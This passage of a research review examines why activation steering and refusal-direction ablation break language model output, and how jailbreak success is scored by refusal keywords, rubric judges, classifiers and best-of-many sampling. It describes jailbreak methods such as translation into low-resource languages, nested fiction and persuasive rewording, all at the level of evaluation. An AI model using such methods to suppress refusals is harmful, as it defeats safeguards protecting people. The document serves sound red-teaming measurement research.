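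Measurements on eleven language models are consistent with this explanation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that as the strength increased, most tokens related to the trait became more likely, peaked and then declined as the remaining few took over. At a strength of 200, a few tokens dominated, and most were words for the trait, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. The best strength would be one where the trait's vocabulary is likely but still varied. For some layers and traits, however, the most likely token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or full stop, and the output degenerated.

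They also measured the damage on a million tokens of web text, using cross-entropy, which rises as a model gives less probability to the correct next word. They prove that, in a simplified model, this damage grows with the square of the steering strength when steering is weak, so doubling the strength quadruples the damage. The real models showed the same curve near zero, and at high strengths the damage levelled off, as expected if the scores no longer depend on the prompt. In this theory, any steering does some damage, but weak steering does so little that it is hard to notice. That would fit the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the previous section, where mean coherence fell only from 95 to 94 at strength 1.

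### Activations outside their usual range

Most steering experiments use strengths between these extremes, where explanations for the collapse are hypotheses. The most common is that later layers have learned during training to handle only the activations that ordinary text produces, which lie within a limited region of the available space, often called the activation manifold. Under this hypothesis, strong steering pushes activations out of that region, and the later layers then respond unpredictably.

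Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a quantitative model on this idea in *Why Steering Works*. They took pairs of prepared answers to the same question, one showing a trait such as power-seeking and the other its opposite. As their measure of usefulness, they used the total probability that Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave to both answers. This total was highest near zero steering, fell as the strength rose in either direction and eventually levelled off. They then assumed that a "validity" factor declines with distance from the usual region, chose a bell-shaped formula for it and fitted it to the data. In most settings the fit explained over 95% of the variation.

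The good fit is weak evidence about the cause, because the formula for usefulness has eight adjustable values per curve and would match almost any smooth hump. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how far the activations were from the usual region, so the distance in their explanation is an assumption. The levelling off also follows from the result of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which doesn't involve a usual region. Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't specific to activation steering.

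*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a random steering vector, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals one that some prompt could produce is zero. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and a random shift almost never lands on another point. But this is true even of shifts far too small to affect the text, so the theorem doesn't show that steered activations are far enough from those points to make the text collapse, as the hypothesis requires.

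*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies activations that represent a model's estimate of the mean of a distribution of numbers, with means from 300 to 700. These activations lie along a curve, so a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. When the researchers steered along the straight line, the model's predictions no longer resembled the target distributions. Steering along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target. The path evidently matters for number estimates, but the experiment did not test whether it also affects the coherence of long answers.

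The direction of the push and the model's tolerance must matter as well as how far the push moves the activations. At the strongest random pushes that Korznikov and colleagues tried, Llama3.1-8B still gave some readable harmful answers, although its activations were far out of range by any ordinary measure. Falcon3-7B started to produce nonsense at much smaller relative strengths. Izawa and colleagues found that text collapsed faster when they steered toward extreme personas, which also suggests that distance isn't the only factor.

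### Errors that grow, and vectors that carry too much

Another hypothesis is that later layers magnify a small error in the edit. The best evidence for this comes from *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which looks for directions in which a tiny change to the steering vector changes behaviour disproportionately. The paper finds them using the second derivatives of a loss that measures the intended behaviour, which show how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

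The researchers then removed the sharpest part of ordinary steering vectors. The vectors barely changed: their cosine with the originals stayed above 0.974, and they were typically less than 3% shorter. That cosine implies that the removed part had at most 23% of the original length. But curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of four, and by up to twelve. Steering along the sharp directions had the opposite of the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. In a jailbreak experiment, both adding and subtracting these directions disrupted control.

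A small part of a steering vector can therefore cause much of the harm. Amplification would have this effect, but the measurements concern behaviour under small changes. They don't track an error from layer to layer or establish that it grows until the text breaks.

The effect of an edit also seems to depend on the layer where it is made. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning worked about equally well at different layers. But when the shift from one layer reached a much later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for that later layer. Edits at different depths therefore appear to work in different ways, and the last-layer formula may not hold even approximately for earlier layers. This result isn't evidence that the shift grows, because an angle doesn't measure size.

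The steering vector itself may also contribute to the collapse. A direction computed from two sets of prompts picks up every consistent difference between them, including topic and style, and steering adds all of it to the residual stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) attributes the degraded text to the differences unrelated to the trait. Its method for filtering them out beat all the alternatives on three models and four kinds of task. Izawa and colleagues similarly suspect that editing the residual stream amplifies noise unrelated to the trait, because the stream mixes information from all earlier layers. When they edited only three attention heads instead, the text lost less coherence.

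These improvements are real but indirect evidence. A cleaner vector can change behaviour by the same amount with a smaller total push, and a smaller push does less damage under every hypothesis. Isolating the role of unrelated ingredients would require comparing clean and mixed vectors with the same length and the same effect on the trait.

### Broken text as context

Collapse may also reinforce itself in two ways. First, language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a few repeated words make further repetition more likely. Second, the edit affects more than the current token. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the software repeats the edit at every token position throughout the answer. In the layers above the edit, attention then draws on earlier positions whose internal states the edit has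 already shifted, even if the words themselves are fine.

At the last layer this second route doesn't exist, because no later computation reads the edited activation. Shifted states at earlier positions and later layers that magnify errors therefore can't explain the collapse of Gemma-2-9B, which leaves only the fixed pattern and the text itself as possible causes. One of its broken answers suggests that both played a part, since it opens with a readable "Here's the truth:" and then repeats the word "Here". If the pattern had been strong enough to decide every token by itself, the loop should have begun with the first word. But this is a single answer, and κ may also have changed as the text went on.

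*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) examined whether repetition builds up over conversations of five or ten turns. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty and compassion while a malicious system prompt told it to be deceptive or dismissive. An unsteered copy of the model played the user. They counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Adding the same vector to every token caused a lot of repetition within and across turns. Two methods that edited only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary caused much less.

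We would expect this if steered text made later text worse. But longer conversations contain more sentences to repeat, which is why Herbster and colleagues also report unsteered baselines. The selective methods also edit fewer tokens, so they may do less damage at each step. The experiment therefore doesn't separate feedback from the total amount of steering. Switching the edit off partway through a collapsing answer would separate them. If the unsteered model kept repeating itself, the text alone would be enough to sustain the repetition.

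Steering can damage a model's predictions even without feedback from broken text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on text written by people, and predictions still got worse as steering strength increased. The same was true of the prepared answers that Xu and colleagues used. But feedback could explain how moderate damage at each token turns into the complete failure of an answer.

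A gradual rise in errors per token could cause a steep drop in coherence, such as the one from 313 coherent answers to 63 between strengths 1 and 3 in Qwen3.5-27B, without a sudden change inside the model. Suppose a text never recovers after its first bad token, and each token has the same chance of being bad. If that chance is 0.1%, 77% of answers with 256 tokens remain intact. If it rises to 1%, only 8% do. Real models can recover from a stray word, so these figures exaggerate the effect.

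## What refusal checks and rubric scores count as success

An attack's measured success rate can differ by more than 90 percentage points depending on whether evaluators search the answers for refusal phrases or have a judge model use a rubric to rate how much the answers would help.

### Searching for an apology

Keyword matching, or string matching, checks each answer for a fixed list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". An answer that contains any of them counts as a refusal, and every other answer counts as a success. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* uses 12 phrases, ignores capitalisation and searches the whole answer. The check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, so it remains common. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a 30-phrase list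 as its main measure for about 215,000 answers, alongside a language-model judge.

The rule checks nothing else, so degenerate and off-topic answers pass. The 30-phrase version also requires answers to have at least ten characters, which excludes empty strings but not text that loops.

The keyword check's error grows with steering strength. At strength 5, 309 of Qwen3.5-27B's 313 answers were incoherent. Cao and colleagues didn't report a keyword check for these answers, but text this incoherent would rarely contain a complete apology. A keyword check would therefore probably have given a success rate near 100%, even though no answers were both coherent and harmful. A researcher who chose the strength with the highest keyword score would then have chosen a model whose answers were almost all incoherent.

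A formula that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply to jailbreak scores shows where this error comes from:

reported rate = t × q + f × (1 - q)

Here q is the share of answers that really succeed, t is the share of those successes that the rule counts, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For keyword matching, f is the share of failed answers without a refusal phrase. An unsteered model mostly fails by refusing in stock phrases, so f is close to 0. A strongly steered model mostly fails by writing nonsense, so f is close to 1. Even if no answer succeeds in either case, the reported success rate rises from about 0% without steering to about 100% with strong steering.

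Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to compare models. In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. But the expected success rates based on the judge's labels are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. The same reasoning applies to one model at two steering strengths.

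*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) directly compares a keyword check on steered answers with the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise whether an answer carries out a harmful request. Across four strengths of a refusal steering vector on Gemma-2-2B, the keyword success rate was 1.6 to 2.8 times the classifier's. These ratios are rough because the comparison used only 22 requests. They also don't show how many of the extra successes were broken text and how many were evasive or empty answers.

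Keyword matching can also miss real compliance. If an answer starts with "I'm sorry your last loaf sank" and then gives a full recipe, it counts as a refusal. The result also depends on which phrases are on the list. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) includes "As an", which would match "As an alternative, use rye flour". It doesn't include "I can't", so "I can't help with baking" would count as a success there and a refusal under the 12-phrase list. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work by Mei and colleagues in which a keyword check found no successes for one persuasion attack, while another judge gave success rates of up to 43%.

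### A rubric that asks whether the answer helps

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark because they found that many reported jailbreaks gave an attacker nothing useful. Besides its 313 requests, the benchmark has its own scoring rubric. A judge model reads the request and the answer, writes down its reasoning and then gives three ratings:

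- refused: 1 if the model refused, 0 if it didn't
- specific: from 1 to 5
- convincing: from 1 to 5

The software rescales the last two ratings to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. A rating of 1 becomes 0, 3 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes 1. The score is:

score = (1 - refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 regardless of its other ratings. Under the judge's instructions, a refusal includes any answer that has no content relevant to the request or no specific information that would help the user. Souly and colleagues gave these answers a 0 because they had noticed that a model answering an irrelevant question could get high scores on the other ratings.

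The table shows how a careful judge might use the rubric to rate four invented answers to the question of how to make a sourdough loaf. The ratings have not been rescaled.

| Answer | Refused | Specific | Convincing | Score | Keyword matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loaf the loaf the the loaf loaf" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | success |
| A detailed paragraph about canals | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | success |
| "Mix flour, water and starter, let it rise, then bake until done." | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.375 | success |
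| "I'm sorry your last loaf sank. Use 500 g of flour, 350 g of water…" and so on to the oven temperature | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.875 | refusal |

The rescaled ratings in the third row are 0.25 and 0.5, which average 0.375. Those in the fourth row are 1 and 0.75, which average 0.875. Keyword matching reverses this order because it rejects only the fourth answer, which is the one someone could bake from.

The relevance rule matters most for the answer about canals, which would otherwise score a perfect 1, ahead of the recipe. The loop would score 0 even without the rule if the judge gave it the lowest ratings. A stricter judge could decide that the third answer contains nothing specific enough to help and mark it as a refusal, which would lower its score to 0.

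Papers also differ in how they turn these scores into a result. Averaging the four scores gives 0.31, while counting only scores above 0.5 as successes gives a success rate of 25%, compared with 75% for keyword matching.

A low average score, like a low coherent harmful rate, can come from refusals or from broken text. The judge's "refused" rating is broad enough to cover both, so if a study published these ratings as a refusal rate, that rate could rise at high steering strengths even if the model refused nothing.

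The rubric also doesn't directly measure whether the answer is correct. A confidently written recipe with the wrong oven temperature could get full marks, especially since the judge is instructed to choose the higher rating when unsure. Souly and colleagues considered ten quality ratings, including "useful" and "comprehensive", and kept the two that best predicted their own scores for answers to 15 requests.

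### How well the scores matched human ratings in 2024

Souly and colleagues compared the rubric's scores with human ratings. Five hired labellers rated the answers that four models gave to 60 of the benchmark's requests under 17 kinds of jailbreak. The researchers included Dolphin, a version of Mixtral with its safety training removed, because the jailbreaks rarely worked on the other three models. They asked the labellers to imagine being malicious users, rate how much each answer helped and check facts with a web search. They rescaled the median of the five ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated it as the correct score. This produced 1,361 labelled answers.

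| Scorer | Average overstatement | Average size of error | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.484 | 0.580 | -0.394 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The first column is the average of the scorer's rating minus the human rating, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. On this measure, keyword matching scored answers too high by almost half the scale. The second column ignores the direction of the error. Together, the columns show that keyword matching overstated ratings by an average of 0.532 per answer and understated them by 0.048, while the rubric overstated them by about 0.045 and understated them by about 0.033. The rubric's overall bias is tiny partly because its errors offset each other. The difference between 0.012 and 0.013 is within their margins of error, which are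 both about 0.01.

The last column compares how the scorers and the labellers ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Keyword matching has a negative value, so it tended to give higher ratings to jailbreaks that the labellers found less useful. With only 17 jailbreaks, a correlation of this size could be due to chance, but there is no sign that keyword matching ranked them correctly. Souly and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a tendency for jailbreaks that suppress refusals to also make a model less capable, a claim that a later section examines.

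These results come from the people who designed the rubric, so a more recent outside test is useful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers with human labels on two existing datasets, using an uncensored Qwen model as the judge wherever a scorer needed one. On 400 answers that included refusals, the StrongREJECT rubric agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On the other dataset, the rubric agreed 93.0% of the time. JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, was the best scorer on both datasets, though its developers built one of them.

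The second dataset is particularly relevant to keyword matching because its creators had removed explicit refusals. Human labelers judged only 73 of its 330 answers (22%) successful, but all 330 would have passed even a flawless refusal check. The rubric's 93.0% is less impressive than it sounds, because a scorer that rejected every answer would have been right 78% of the time.

Neither test covers text broken by steering. All 17 jailbreaks in the 2024 validation worked through the prompt, for example by assigning the model a role, encoding the request or translating it. Some of them produced unreadable text. Under the guidelines, labellers mark down the long strings that result when a model fails to write in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. But a failed encoding doesn't look much like a page of one repeated word, and a judge may treat the two differently, so the low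 bias from 2024 may not hold for strongly steered answers.

### 144, 94 or 4 successes

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues applied three scorers to eight jailbreaks. They tested each jailbreak with 50 harmful requests on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), for 150 cases per jailbreak. The scorers were keyword matching, a classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of answers, and a rubric judge. The rubric judge was Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

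The largest gap was for a jailbreak that translates the request into languages with comparatively little training text (Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani) and translates the answers back into English. The table compares its successes out of 150 with those of two other jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
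| Nested fictional story | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Persuasive rewording | 93 | 10 | 79 |

Translation was the most effective of the eight jailbreaks according to keyword matching and the classifier, and the least effective according to the rubric judge. The rubric's low success count doesn't depend much on the cutoff of 0.5. Translation's average rubric scores were between 0.005 and 0.035, so even with a cutoff of 0.25, at most 11 of the 150 cases could have passed.

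Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 Vicuna answers that the classifier had scored. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. A harmless equivalent would be receiving "Write a recipe for rye bread" in Zulu and replying "A recipe for rye bread". Such an answer contains no apology and no help. The classifier accepted 40 of the 50 answers, so it must have counted at least 21 of the 31 translations as successful attacks.

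Disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong. For the translated answers, the manual review does, at least if success means answering the request. No such review exists for the fictional story, where the classifier found no successes and the rubric judge found 56. The classifier may have missed harmful content because it was presented as fiction, or the rubric judge may have counted a vivid story as a success when it contained nothing usable. The two may also define success differently. Choosing between these explanations would require human labels for the individual answers.

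Souly and colleagues validated the rubric judge's instructions with GPT-4o-mini, but nobody has checked how accurately Qwen3-30B applies them in this study. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive rewordings, and its scores gave that jailbreak a 100% success rate on Vicuna. It may have given inflated scores to attacks it helped write.

Keyword matching was also too strict in some cases. With persuasive rewording on Vicuna, it counted 46 of the 50 requests as successes, while the rubric judge counted all 50. Every answer to the other four requests contained a listed refusal phrase, but the rubric judge still gave a high score.

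All eight jailbreaks work through the prompt and none edits the activations, so the counts are weak evidence of how large the error is for steered text. The type of mistake does carry over. Like the paragraph about canals, a bare translation passes the refusal check without responding to the request.

### The best of many samples

The success rate also depends on how many answers each request gets. Most studies count requests, not answers, so a request is a success if any of its answers passes. Suppose each answer passes with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one answer fails is 1 - p, and the chance that all K answers fail is (1 - p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

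1 - (1 - p)^K

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of counting as a success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with a single answer, 60% with 90 answers and 98% with 392. The model is equally likely to comply on any given answer in all three cases.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older one. Huang and colleagues' method generated 392 answers per request and used a scoring model to choose the best, while the older method generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent requests with no jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model and requests, also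 with about 50 attempts but with a slightly different judge. The 83% is partly due to some requests being barely harmful, such as asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using the average p for a whole benchmark usually gives too high a result. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success per answer, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 answers. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only one request succeeds no matter how many answers the researchers generate. Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the fictional-story jailbreak succeeded on 32% of requests to Vicuna with one answer each, according to the rubric judge. If every request had the same chance of success, five answers each should have raised this to 85%. The actual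 rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

False positives accumulate in the same way as real successes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers. With 50 answers per request and independent errors, the measured success rate would be about 39% even if the model never complied. Broken text makes this worse for keyword matching. If 5% of a steered model's answers were nonsense and the rest were refusals, a keyword check on the best of 50 would count 92% of requests as successes.

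Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, without a jailbreak and at an ordinary randomness setting. All three scorers had found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers, keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric judge 50%. Some of the accepted answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. From an informal reading, the researchers estimated the true rate at about 42%.

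The increase from zero to 42% is a real finding about safety, though the exact figure is uncertain. If all requests had the same odds, a success rate of just 0.6% per answer would be enough to produce it, and a test with one answer for each of 50 requests would usually find no successes. The other 58 percentage points of the keyword score come from the counting method.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to check 6,642 answers that a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT scorer had flagged as harmful. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the scorer's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the spelling of a request and tries up to 10,000 times. In the researchers' main example, it had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. They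 recommend collecting several flagged answers per request rather than stopping at the first, since one flagged answer may well be a mistake.

Researchers can take the best of several samples in a steering experiment without saying so. If they try five steering strengths and count a request as successful when any of them works, each request has had five chances, so a fair comparison would give the unsteered model five attempts too. Counting the best attempt is reasonable for estimating what a patient attacker could get, since the attacker can also retry. But the attacker would still have to recognise which answer is correct, which is hard for someone who doesn't already know it.

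## How judges and coherence filters treat degenerate text

Trained classifiers can disagree almost completely about degenerate text, so replacing a keyword check with one doesn't settle how to count it. Researchers therefore often add a coherence filter to detect broken answers, but every published filter misses some broken text and removes some readable text.

### Opposite labels for the same answers

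In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo scored steered answers with two standard classifiers: the HarmBench classifier and Llama-Guard-3-8B, a Meta model that labels conversations safe or unsafe. Ordinary ablation at the last layer turned half of Gemma-2-9B's answers to 240 harmful requests into loops. The HarmBench classifier labelled 2 of these 120 looping answers harmful (1.7%), while Llama-Guard labelled 118 harmful (98.3%). On the 120 fluent answers, the two rates were close, at about 29% and 32%.

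The HarmBench classifier's figure is probably low because its instructions require a clear and more than minimal instance of the harmful behaviour, and a page of "Here Here Here" doesn't contain one. Llama-Guard's high figure is harder to explain. Llama-Guard receives the request as well as the answer, so when the answer is meaningless, the label may reflect the harmful request. Dang and Ngo didn't test this, but one could do so by pairing the same loops with harmless requests and checking whether the labels change to safe.

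The disagreement affects which method looks like the stronger attack. Dang and Ngo compared ordinary ablation with their corrected version, centered ablation, which rarely produces loops. The table gives the attack success rates on Gemma-2-9B.

| Scoring rule | Ordinary ablation | Centered ablation |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, all answers | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| HarmBench classifier, degenerate answers count as failures | 14.4% | 14.0% |
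| Llama-Guard, all answers | 64.8% | 18.4% |
| Llama-Guard, degenerate answers count as failures | 15.8% | 17.3% |

Llama-Guard scored ordinary ablation 46.4 points higher than centered ablation. Counting degenerate answers as failures lowered ordinary ablation's score by 49 points but centered ablation's by only 1.1. This put centered ablation ahead by 1.5 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

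Before this correction, the 46-point difference was significant for all six samples of prompts that Dang and Ngo used to compute the direction. But significance tests only account for random variation, and Llama-Guard made the same mistake every time, so repeating the experiment couldn't have exposed it.

The close agreement on fluent text doesn't extend to every model. When degenerate answers were counted as failures, ordinary ablation on Qwen2.5-0.5B had a success rate of 49.7% according to the HarmBench classifier and 77.8% according to Llama-Guard. On Gemma-2-2B, the two classifiers led to different conclusions about the ablation methods. Llama-Guard scored centered ablation 11.2 points below ordinary ablation, a significant difference in all six samples. The HarmBench classifier scored it 2.6 points lower, which was not significant in any of them. Only about 1% of this model's answers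 counted as degenerate, so the filter could have little effect on these scores. The classifiers may have different thresholds for harm, or some of the answers may contain damage that the filter doesn't detect.

The HarmBench classifier doesn't always reject degenerate text either. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 3% of the answers were degenerate, and counting them as failures lowered the classifier's success rate from 51.1% to 49.7%. It must therefore have labelled nearly half of them harmful, though that is only three or four answers per run. These answers may have started with harmful text and looped later, which would make the label defensible. The Gemma-2-9B answer that Dang and Ngo quote starts to loop after three words, so the 1.7% may apply only to answers that break down almost immediately.

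### One hundred answers

Suppose a strongly steered model responds to 100 harmful requests with 20 refusals, 30 coherent harmful answers and 50 degenerate ones. Assume that both classifiers label the refusals and the coherent answers correctly, and that they treat degenerate text as they did for Gemma-2-9B. The success rates are then:

- Keyword matching: 30 + 50 = 80%
- Llama-Guard: 30 + 0.983 × 50 = about 79%
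- HarmBench classifier: 30 + 0.017 × 50 = about 31%
- Coherent harmful rate: 30%

Llama-Guard gives almost the same result as a search for apologies, although Meta trained it to recognise harmful content.

Suppose a second model responds to the same requests with 70 refusals, 30 coherent harmful answers and no degenerate text. All four of its rates are 30%. Keyword matching and Llama-Guard would make the first model look more than twice as vulnerable, even though both models gave the same number of readable harmful answers.

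### A second score, or a rule for the judge

Arditi and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each answer two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the answer contains a listed refusal phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The safety score is 1 if the answer contains no harmful content and 0 if it does. An ordinary refusal scores 1 on both, and a harmful answer with no refusal phrase scores 0 on both.

One researcher gave the example of a steered model that endlessly writes "turtle turtle turtle". Its answer gets a refusal score of 0 and a safety score of 1, because it contains neither a refusal nor harmful content. Together, the two scores distinguish this answer from both a refusal and a successful jailbreak.

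The first model above has an average refusal score of 0.2 and an average safety score of 0.7. The gap of 0.5 is the share of degenerate answers. In real data, the gap is harder to interpret because off-topic text, warnings without a stock apology and empty compliance also widen it, while answers that apologise and then comply narrow it.

The two scores also depend on the classifier used for the safety score. If Llama-Guard-3-8B gave the turtle answer the same label it gave Gemma-2-9B's loops, the answer would score 0 on both, the same as a successful jailbreak. The average safety score in the example would fall to about 0.21, and the gap would almost disappear.

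Korznikov and colleagues instead rely on telling the judge to label incoherent or repetitive text as safe. A judge that followed this rule perfectly would give the first model a success rate of 30%.

However, the instructions are inconsistent about answers that are only partly broken. Suppose an answer gives real harmful details and then starts to loop. Under the repetition rule, it should be labeled safe. But the decision steps at the end of the instructions say to label an answer unsafe whenever it provides key details, and safe only if it avoids them completely, so the judge could reasonably choose either label.

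The check against human labels doesn't show how often the judge dismissed readable harmful answers as repetitive, because Korznikov and colleagues checked only answers that the judge had labelled unsafe. This is acceptable for their stated aim of establishing a lower bound on compliance, but it is more of a problem for the shape of the strength curve. Partly repetitive answers probably become more common as steering gets stronger, so the judge may miss more harmful answers at high strengths and exaggerate the decline.

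### What each filter misses

A coherence filter is a separate test for whether an answer is too broken to count. Examples include the compression test of Dang and Ngo and the coherence score of Cao and colleagues. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) steered several open models toward more refusals and removed answers that failed any of three tests: minimum length, repeated tokens or probability under the unsteered model.

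| Test | An answer fails if | Broken text that passes | Good text that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size | it has at least 200 bytes and shrinks to under 20% of its size | short loops, random words | a long table with nearly identical rows |
| Minimum length | it has fewer than five tokens | any long nonsense | "No." |
| Repeated tokens | one token occurs more than 15 times in a row | a loop of two alternating words | a full recipe that ends in a loop |
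| Probability under the unsteered model | the average log-probability per token is below -5 | most loops | a correct list of serial numbers |
| Judge's coherence score | it scores 50 or less out of 100 | readable text with irrelevant passages | a rambling answer with useful facts |

The compression software replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence, so a loop shrinks to almost nothing. An answer that combines prose and a loop shrinks more than prose alone but less than a loop alone. If 40% of an answer is prose that shrinks to half its size and the rest is a loop that shrinks to nearly zero, the whole answer shrinks to about 20% of its original size, which is the threshold.

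Dang and Ngo limited answers to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. An answer that began looping after 80 readable words would therefore usually count as fluent, while one that began looping after 60 would count as degenerate, even if those 60 words contained everything the user asked for.

The probability test runs the finished answer through the unsteered model, which assigns each token a probability given the text before it. An average log-probability of -5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7% per token (e^-5). Randomly chosen words would usually fall below this, but a loop wouldn't, because once a word has occurred twenty times in a row, the unsteered model also gives another repetition a probability close to 1, which is a log-probability close to 0.

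Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the probability test needs a repetition test alongside it. But the repetition test of Khan and colleagues catches only a single token that repeats without interruption. An answer that alternates "loaf the loaf the" up to the length limit never has the same token twice in a row. It is also long enough and predictable enough to pass the other two tests, though the compression test would catch it.

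The probability test is unlikely to remove a harmful answer of normal length just because the unsteered model would have refused. Suppose the first token of a 100-token answer has a log-probability of -15 because the unsteered model would almost certainly have started with an apology. If the other 99 tokens average -1, the average for the whole answer is -1.14, far above the cutoff.

The result for very short answers depends heavily on the test. A model that gave only empty answers would have a collapse rate of zero under the compression test, because none of its answers would reach 200 bytes. Dang and Ngo also run a keyword check that counts an empty answer as a refusal, so this model would appear to refuse everything. The 30-phrase check from the previous section would count the same answers as failed attacks. Khan and colleagues' five-token minimum would remove them from the data. It also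 removes one-word refusals, even though the study measures refusals.

Fluent off-topic prose, such as the paragraph about canals, passes every test that only measures length, repetition or probability. A judge can catch it only if its instructions include relevance as part of coherence and the judge applies them consistently.

Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that answers can pass a coherence filter even when they contain a good deal of irrelevant text. They took the answers that had passed both their harm test and the coherence cutoff of 50, and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how much programming content these answers contained that the request didn't call for. On the StrongREJECT requests, answers from the copy of Qwen3.5-27B retrained on insecure code averaged 40, while the steered model's answers averaged 11.

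GPT-4o-mini gave both the coherence and harm scores, so the coherence score isn't an independent check on the harm score. A confusing answer could make both scores wrong.

The compression test also seems to miss broken text in practice. In another experiment, Dang and Ngo reversed the sign of centered ablation to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse more, and tested the model with jailbreak prompts. At a strength of 2, about 1% of all answers collapsed, and both classifiers gave an attack success rate of 0.8% on the fluent ones. At a strength of 3, 28% collapsed. On the answers that passed the filter, the HarmBench classifier gave 1.8% and Llama-Guard gave 7.6%. Most likely, some of these answers were broken and Llama-Guard labelled them harmful, as it had done with Gemma-2-9B's loops.

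### Failures, exclusions and separate categories

Researchers must also decide how to count the answers that a filter flags as degenerate. Cao and colleagues count them as failed attacks, and so do Dang and Ngo in their main results. The success rate then estimates the chance that a request gets a readable harmful answer. The harm classifier's labels for the flagged answers no longer affect this rate, which is why the 46-point difference disappeared.

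Reporting degenerate answers as a separate category shows whether a low rate of harmful answers comes from refusals or from broken text. But it gives no single figure for ranking attacks, and the category is only as accurate as the filter.

Removing degenerate answers from the data is the riskiest option, because it changes the denominator. In the example with 100 answers, the first model's success rate would be 30 out of 50, or 60%, while the second's would stay at 30%. The first model would again look twice as vulnerable, even though both gave 30 harmful answers.

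Khan and colleagues use this option, which could affect their measure of how easily a feature steers a model. They look for the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests without steering, and steering causes no new refusals but turns 34 of the other 80 answers into nonsense. Removing the nonsense answers raises the refusal rate from 20% to 30.3% (20 of 66), so the coefficient would count as effective.

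This is an extreme case. If refusals broke down as often as other answers, removing the broken ones wouldn't change the rate. But the filter removed about 24% of the results at one of the main layers Khan and colleagues studied, so the effect could be large enough to matter. As a precaution, they left one condition out of their main analysis because degenerate text had disrupted most of the strengths they tested.

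A single paper can also use the same label for rates with different denominators. Dang and Ngo call their filtered success rate "fluent-only" throughout, and in the main results it counts degenerate answers as failures. In the experiment on strengthening refusals, they seem to have excluded degenerate answers from the calculation, because they left the rate blank when every answer from Gemma-2-9B collapsed. Counting those answers as failures would have given 0%. The blank is more informative, since a success rate of 0% would look like a perfect defence.

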